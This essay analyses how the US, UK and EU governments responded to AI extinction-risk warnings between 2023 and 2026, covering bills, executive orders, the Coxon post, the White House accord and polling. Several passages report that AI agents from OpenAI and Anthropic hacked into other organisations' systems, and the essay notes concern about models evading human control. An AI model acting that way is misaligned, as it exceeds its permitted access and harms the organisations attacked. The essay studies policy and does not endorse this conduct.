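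A reader of the AI Futures Project's proposal objected that governments don't reliably follow their interests, and that a public insult from Xi Jinping could change American policy more than any calculation. That makes alarming forecasts more dangerous, since a leader may react to the idea of a race without working out whether racing serves the country's interests. JD Vance doubted a pause because China might not pause too, which shows that beliefs about the other side already matter.

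Forecasters can't avoid this influence by keeping quiet, because officials will then act on someone else's guess. They can publish separate forecasts for different policies, as Sarma and colleagues recommend. A forecaster might say that AGI will probably arrive in 2028 if the US and China race and in 2033 if they agree on limits that each can verify. A minister who hears only "2028" may conclude there's no time for an agreement, although that date assumes there won't be one.

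## What governments did after the warnings, 2023 to 2026

Governments paid more attention to AI risk warnings in 2026 than in 2025, so repetition alone had not made them stop listening. But they made few binding rules in response. By early December 2026, the US Congress had not passed a law to control the most powerful AI models.

Officials show attention through speeches, hearings and summits. They take binding action when they adopt rules that a government can punish companies for breaking. If false alarms had made officials trust warnings less, both attention and binding action should have fallen with each new wave of warnings.

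### 2023: two letters, a summit and an order

Politicians acted within months of the two open letters of spring 2023. It's hard to say how much the letters influenced them, because they had also just seen ChatGPT and GPT-4. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes OpenAI openly asking governments to license powerful models while the European Union rushed to cover generative AI in its AI Act.

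Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, held a summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The EU and 28 countries, including the US and China, signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Britain also set up the testing body now called the AI Security Institute. In a speech the week before, Sunak had quoted the extinction statement but told people not to lose sleep over the risk. He said Britain would not rush to regulate, arguing that nobody could write sensible laws for something they didn't yet fully understand.

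President Joe Biden signed an executive order two days before the summit. It required companies that trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations to tell the government and share their safety test results. That threshold was a thousand times higher than the one The Future Society had proposed for much stricter rules. Biden's stated reasons included fraud, bias, lost jobs and national security, but not extinction. The order did, however, cover models that might evade human control.

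The EU went furthest. Since August 2025, its AI Act has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce the serious risks those models pose. But the European Commission proposed the law in 2021, so the 2023 warnings could have influenced only the parts lawmakers added later.

### 2024: California's veto

In 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator in California, proposed SB 1047, a bill covering AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers of these models would have had to write a safety plan, be able to shut the model down and hire outside auditors. Wiener wanted to prevent disasters such as mass deaths or a cyberattack that did at least $500 million of damage. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported the bill. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Nancy Pelosi, the Democratic former Speaker of the US House, opposed it.

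The legislature passed the bill in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom, also a Democrat, vetoed it on 29 September. He wrote that California "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" before acting, but he objected mainly that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He argued that smaller models might be just as dangerous, so the law could give the public "a false sense of security".

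That was a better reason to extend the bill to some smaller models than to leave the large ones without any of these rules. Newsom also wanted regulation to take account of where people used AI, and he signed more than a dozen narrower AI bills around the same time. He seems to have accepted that the risk was real but rejected this way of dealing with it.

### 2025: Washington turns away and the states go ahead

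Donald Trump repealed Biden's AI order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. In February, Vice President JD Vance told an international summit in Paris that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". He warned that too much regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. By May, Vance had read *AI 2027*, but policy didn't visibly change. In its July action plan, the White House called winning the AI race an economic and national security imperative (GovCIO Media, *White House Unveils AI Action Plan to Secure Global Dominance*).

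OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and many users were disappointed. David Sacks, Trump's AI czar, wrote on X that the "Doomer narratives were wrong". He said the doomers had predicted that one model would improve itself and leave the rest far behind, but that the leading models were performing about equally well.

Sacks was right that the leading models were close together. But *AI 2027*, the best-known scenario of this kind, didn't predict runaway AI until 2027, so the lack of it in August 2025 was no evidence against that forecast. His post is still the clearest case of an American official using failed predictions as an argument. It can't explain Trump's repeal of Biden's order, which came seven months earlier. The Republican Party had promised the repeal in its July 2024 platform, complaining that the order hindered innovation.

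US states did more. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation. On 29 September, a year after vetoing SB 1047, California governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, which requires developers of the largest models to publish their safety frameworks, report serious incidents and not retaliate against whistleblowers. It left out SB 1047's requirements for outside audits and the ability to shut a model down. New York passed a similar law in December. CSIS sees an emerging consensus, in American states and abroad, that developers should adopt and publish safety frameworks.

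In December 2025, Trump signed an order to curb state AI laws. California, Colorado, Connecticut and Illinois were still pressing ahead with theirs the following September, according to *Trump AI Safety Fears Dismissed Over China Race* (Mills, 2026).

Congress passed little AI legislation in 2025. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2025) lists only one enacted law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which covers intimate images, real or AI-generated, posted without consent. Tech Policy Press' *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* adds that the annual defence bill included rules on how the military and intelligence agencies assess and use AI. Neither measure addressed the catastrophes described in the warnings.

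### The first half of 2026

The White House kept the same policy in early 2026. In March it published a legislative framework that would create no new regulators and override state AI laws, according to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026).

Then Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes a remarkable shift afterwards, most noticeably among senior Trump officials, who had spent months dismissing the idea that AI threatened national security.

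The shift had limits. Trump cancelled the planned 21 May signing of an executive order because he disliked the text. Newsday quotes him as saying that the US was ahead of China and he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead". He signed a softer version in June. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that it asked companies for a month's access to advanced models before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft. Participation is voluntary. Outsiders also had difficulty judging the review process, and in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) a group of organisations asked the White House to publish its framework for examining new models.

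In Congress, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan had released a draft of the Great American AI Act in June, before the September warnings. It would have blocked state laws on AI model development for three years, according to FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Bullock thought it was the best federal plan for frontier AI safety so far, but that the ban on state laws made it worse than nothing. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reports opposition from industry, civil society and labour groups.

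On 23 July, Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced the core of the draft as the FRONTIER Act. This took seven weeks, which the forum post *Congress moves at tech pace* calls fast for Congress on any subject. The next stage was slower. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that by mid-September, none of the 11 AI bills that had passed committee that summer had reached the House floor.

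### September 2026: the warning from inside Anthropic

Jacob Coxon, who worked on the early stage of training AI models, announced on 8 September that he had left Anthropic. He had been there for four months and gave up his equity. He wrote on X that the people building AI sincerely believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade".

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, confirmed this the same week. BNN Bloomberg's *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules* (2026) quotes his post: "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans." He personally put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, wrote that it "could happen in the next few years".

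Coxon's most quoted sentence is about what his colleagues believe, and several of them confirmed it. It is therefore one of the better-supported statements in the debate, but it doesn't show whether those beliefs are correct. Hubinger gave his figure as a personal view, and nobody could check how he had reached it.

Coxon's post had more than 150 million views by 10 September. The warning came soon after OpenAI and Anthropic reported that their AI agents had hacked into other organisations' systems, so members of Congress were reacting to both a forecast and real incidents.

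#### Alarm in Congress

Dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats, called for urgent action. Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, describes them as being at the "concepts of a plan" stage, and their proposals had little in common:

| Who | Proposal |
|---|---|
| Ted Lieu (Democrat) and Nathaniel Moran (Republican) | Require a "kill switch" that a person can use to stop an AI system |
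| Bernie Sanders (independent) and Greg Casar (Democrat) | Pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence |
| Ruben Gallego (Democrat) | Create a bipartisan committee on AI |
| Anna Paulina Luna (Republican) | Call a special session of Congress |

Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, was already drafting a bill on catastrophic risks with the Republican leader John Thune and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar, according to The Korea Daily's *AI extinction risk* (2026). Cruz worked on the bill even though he suspected that the AI companies giving the warning wanted rules that would profit them.

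On 15 September the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal asked Senate leaders for a vote on a bill they had introduced a year earlier, which would create a federal programme to assess and monitor AI systems. In a letter quoted in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026), they wrote that recent hacking by AI agents had "removed lingering doubts" about the damage such agents could do, and that industry-led evaluations weren't enough.

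#### No agreement on what to do

Most Senate bills need 60 votes out of 100, so a law would have needed support from both parties. Several bipartisan groups had formed, but they wanted different laws. *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) reports that OpenAI was the strongest supporter of the talks in Cruz's committee. Anthropic, Democrats and AI safety groups feared the talks would let the industry police itself.

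When Coxon posted, the House had only four working days left before a six-week break for the elections. Speaker Mike Johnson planned a vote on data centres but not on AI safety, and said that Congress should "not smother American innovation". Many Democrats talked about AI as something to take up in 2027, when they hoped to be in the majority.

Some members doubted the warning itself. The senior Democrat on one House committee, speaking anonymously, told Solender that Coxon was wrong and that people who made "extreme predictions like that" usually undermined their own credibility. This is the best evidence of a cry-wolf effect in Congress, but it is a single remark, and the lawmaker may have been reacting more to how extreme the forecast was than to earlier forecasts that had failed. The lawmaker still wanted Congress to understand AI better and supported a special committee.

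#### Dismissal by the administration

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, told a defence conference on 10 September that it was easy to get caught in a "doom loop" about mass unemployment and the end of humanity. Claims Journal's *Top Pentagon Official Rejects Anthropic Researcher's AI Warning* (2026) reports that he attributed the alarm to fear of data centres and change, "all the fears that have coalesced in one well-written tweet". He thought the free market, industry cooperation and contact with the government could limit any harm.

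Michael had his own reasons to discount a warning from Anthropic. He had helped lead the Pentagon's failed negotiations with the company over limits on military use of its AI. The Pentagon then declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the company sued. But Coxon had accused Anthropic, his former employer, of gambling with people's lives, so his post was not a defence of the company.

When asked the same day whether he had any concerns about extinction, Trump answered, "No, I don't have any." Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules* that Trump was instead worried about losing to China, which he estimated was about a year behind. The European Commission called for global rules that week.

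On 12 September, Amodei published a three-part plan to slow AI development, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk endorsed it. Trump responded two days later, writing that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. According to The Express Tribune's *Trump says US has tools to keep AI safe* (2026), he also wrote that the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies, and that only China was happy about the "SICK conspiracy" against AI.

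In another post that day, he called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax and compared it to the investigations and impeachments he had faced. He also asked when the leaders of any industry had ever demanded rules that could bankrupt them. Some people would take such a demand as a sign that the leaders were sincere.

Trump was accusing people of lying, which is the older meaning of crying wolf. His stated reasons did not include the claim that earlier AI predictions had failed.

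### The White House accord and its deadlines

On 29 September, two weeks after calling the danger from AI a hoax, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns Musk's xAI. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page document calling for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution.

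The companies agreed to let independent auditors check whether their systems work as intended. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that they also promised to try to stop their AI from hacking or entering other systems "in unintended ways". That promise was a direct response to the summer's incidents. Coxon had warned of extinction, but the accord deals mainly with failures that had already happened.

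The signatories disagreed about how much they had achieved. Amodei called the accord only "a start". Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to Trump's leadership. The text mentions future "laws or regulations" but does not specify any.

A White House task force adopted its charter in mid-October, according to *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). On 3 December it agreed the first deadlines with the companies. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each company must form an internal safety team and hire an external auditor by the end of the year. Deadlines for control standards and board reviews fall in January, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

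The accord's deadlines make it easier to check, since anyone will be able to ask on 1 January whether a company has an auditor, but there is no penalty for missing them. A company that chooses and pays its own auditor can also look for a lenient one. Financial audits have the same problem, which is why financial auditors answer to regulators and courts.

### Three bills and no law

Lawmakers had three major frontier AI bills before them at the start of December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models.

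| Bill | Main sponsor | What sets it apart |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Lori Trahan | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Adam Schiff | Developers need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Don Beyer, with a Republican, Celeste Maloy | Government evaluators inside AI companies, and power to limit how fast AI improves |

None of the three bills would override stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues call this a remarkable change in what is politically acceptable. Only six months earlier, the leading bill included a three-year ban on such laws. They also note that the MONITOR Act would in effect put the Trump administration's current approach into law, so the White House was apparently vetting models more firmly than the voluntary June order suggests.

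Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect 18 months after passage. If Congress passed it in January 2027, they would begin in July 2028, later than the dates in Coxon's warning and the *AI 2027* team's latest forecast. A sponsor who believes those dates needs some measures that start sooner.

Members of Congress introduced more than 150 AI bills in the two years to January 2025, and none became law, according to Aipolis' *A Framework for Federal AI Policy*. But Congress passes fewer than 2% of all bills. If each of 150 bills had a 1.5% chance of passing, we would expect about two to pass, and the chance that none did would be roughly 10% (0.985¹⁵⁰). Some AI measures also become law as part of larger bills, as they did in the defence bill. AI bills have therefore done somewhat worse than average, but not by enough to show that Congress was dismissing the warnings.

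### What the public thinks

Americans' concern about AI barely fell after 2023, the year of the two letters, which is some evidence that they weren't tiring of the warnings. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share who were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, and was still 51% in 2024 and 50% in 2025.

In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 17 to 20 September 2026, reported by The Straits Times, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm to society, and 55% thought it would be good to slow AI development. So at least 18% were worried but didn't say a slowdown would be good. They may fear losing to China or prefer stricter rules to slower progress. The poll took place less than two weeks after Coxon's post, so the answers may partly reflect a week of frightening news.

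Many people can worry about AI without basing their vote on it. Hardly any Americans named technology as the country's most important problem at the end of 2025, so politicians could ignore the worry with little electoral risk. Data centres were a greater electoral risk for Republicans before the November elections because they affected electricity bills in particular towns.

### Did officials stop listening?

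Six explanations for the governments' behaviour predict different patterns:

| Explanation | What should have happened | Fit with events |
|---|---|---|
| Cry-wolf effect | Each wave of warnings gets less attention and action | Poor, because attention rose in 2026 |
| Visible capability gains | Officials respond after an impressive model or an accident | Good for attention, poor for laws |
| Who gave the warning | Insiders get a bigger response than outsiders | Partly right for attention |
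| Party control | Policy changes when another party takes over | Good for January 2025, poor for 2024 and 2026 |
| Lobbying | Rules that companies oppose fail or get weaker | Fairly good, though companies disagree |
| Rivalry with China | Governments reject anything that might slow AI down | Good for Trump's stated reasons, poor for timing |

Events from 2023 to 2025 give the cry-wolf effect decent support, but their order and the response in 2026 count against it. The warnings of 2023 brought a summit and a binding order, and two years later the American government had repealed the order and was mocking the doomers. The promise of repeal, however, came before the complaint about failed predictions. Attention then rose sharply in 2026, despite three more years of warnings.

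A weaker cry-wolf effect may still exist. Perhaps Congress would have acted in September 2026 if nobody had exaggerated in 2023. No one can observe what Congress would have done without the earlier warnings, so this remains possible. The repeated warnings may also have helped. Hawley and Blumenthal had a bill ready when AI agents started hacking other organisations, and so did Obernolte and Trahan. Without them, the sponsors might have had to start from scratch.

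Visible progress best explains when governments paid attention. They responded in 2023 after GPT-4, lost interest around the disappointing launch of GPT-5, and responded again in 2026 after Mythos and the hacking incidents. Bullock dates the change among Trump's officials to Mythos, and the letter from Hawley and Blumenthal cites the incidents. Officials seem to respond more to what they can see than to measurements. For example, AI's time horizon kept growing on trend in 2025, while Washington treated the danger as a fantasy.

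Coxon's position inside Anthropic surely helped his post spread, but insiders had warned before. The heads of the main AI companies signed the extinction statement in 2023. In June 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind signed an open letter that mentioned human extinction, and Congress did not react with alarm. These signers were at least as credible as Coxon, so the stronger reaction in 2026 was probably due to the incidents, along with his much blunter wording.

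### Why attention rarely became law

The change of president explains why Biden's order lasted only 15 months. Party differences don't explain Newsom's veto, since both the governor and the legislature were Democratic, or why Trump's officials changed their tone in 2026. Republican leaders in Congress did hold back votes that autumn, while many of the loudest calls for action came from Democrats. If those leaders were the main obstacle, more AI bills should reach a vote in 2027, after the Democrats' victory in the November midterm elections. Trump could still veto any bill that passed, and Congress would need two-thirds majorities to override him.

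Part of the evidence that lobbying influenced policy is how the measures changed between drafts. The largest companies opposed California's SB 1047, which failed, and SB 53 later passed without SB 1047's audit and shutdown requirements. The access period in the June 2026 order fell from 90 days to a month. AI executives and investors were also among the largest individual donors in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a group that supports Trump. Greg Brockman of OpenAI and his wife gave $25 million.

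None of this shows that a donation bought a decision. A governor can remove a rule because it is a bad one, and the industry doesn't always win. The Senate's 99–1 vote preserved state laws that many technology companies wanted to block. The companies also disagree with each other, as OpenAI and Anthropic did over the Senate talks. Lobbying probably explains what the rules contain better than whether they exist. OpenAI supported California's September 2026 law on independent AI auditors, and the companies also accepted audits in the White House accord.

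Trump cites rivalry with China more often than any other reason, including when he canceled the order in May and when he dismissed the warnings in September. But China was already a rival in 2023, when Biden made companies report their tests and China signed the Bletchley declaration. Rivalry also can't explain why Trump refused to sign an order in May and signed a similar one in June, though it does help explain which measures he accepts. Audits and security tests take little time, whereas a pause gives up some of the lead. If the US is a year ahead, as Trump said, a 90-day pause that China ignored would use up about a quarter of the lead. That is a real loss, but a president who thought the risk of losing control was 10% might well accept it.

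These six explanations overlap, and there are too few episodes to separate them, but they can explain different things. The timing of attention follows what AI has visibly done, while party politics, company pressure and fear of China do more to determine which rules survive. Solender points out that big bipartisan laws in the US now mostly follow crises, such as the pandemic. If that holds for AI, a forecast is unlikely to produce a federal law until some of the harm it predicts has already happened.
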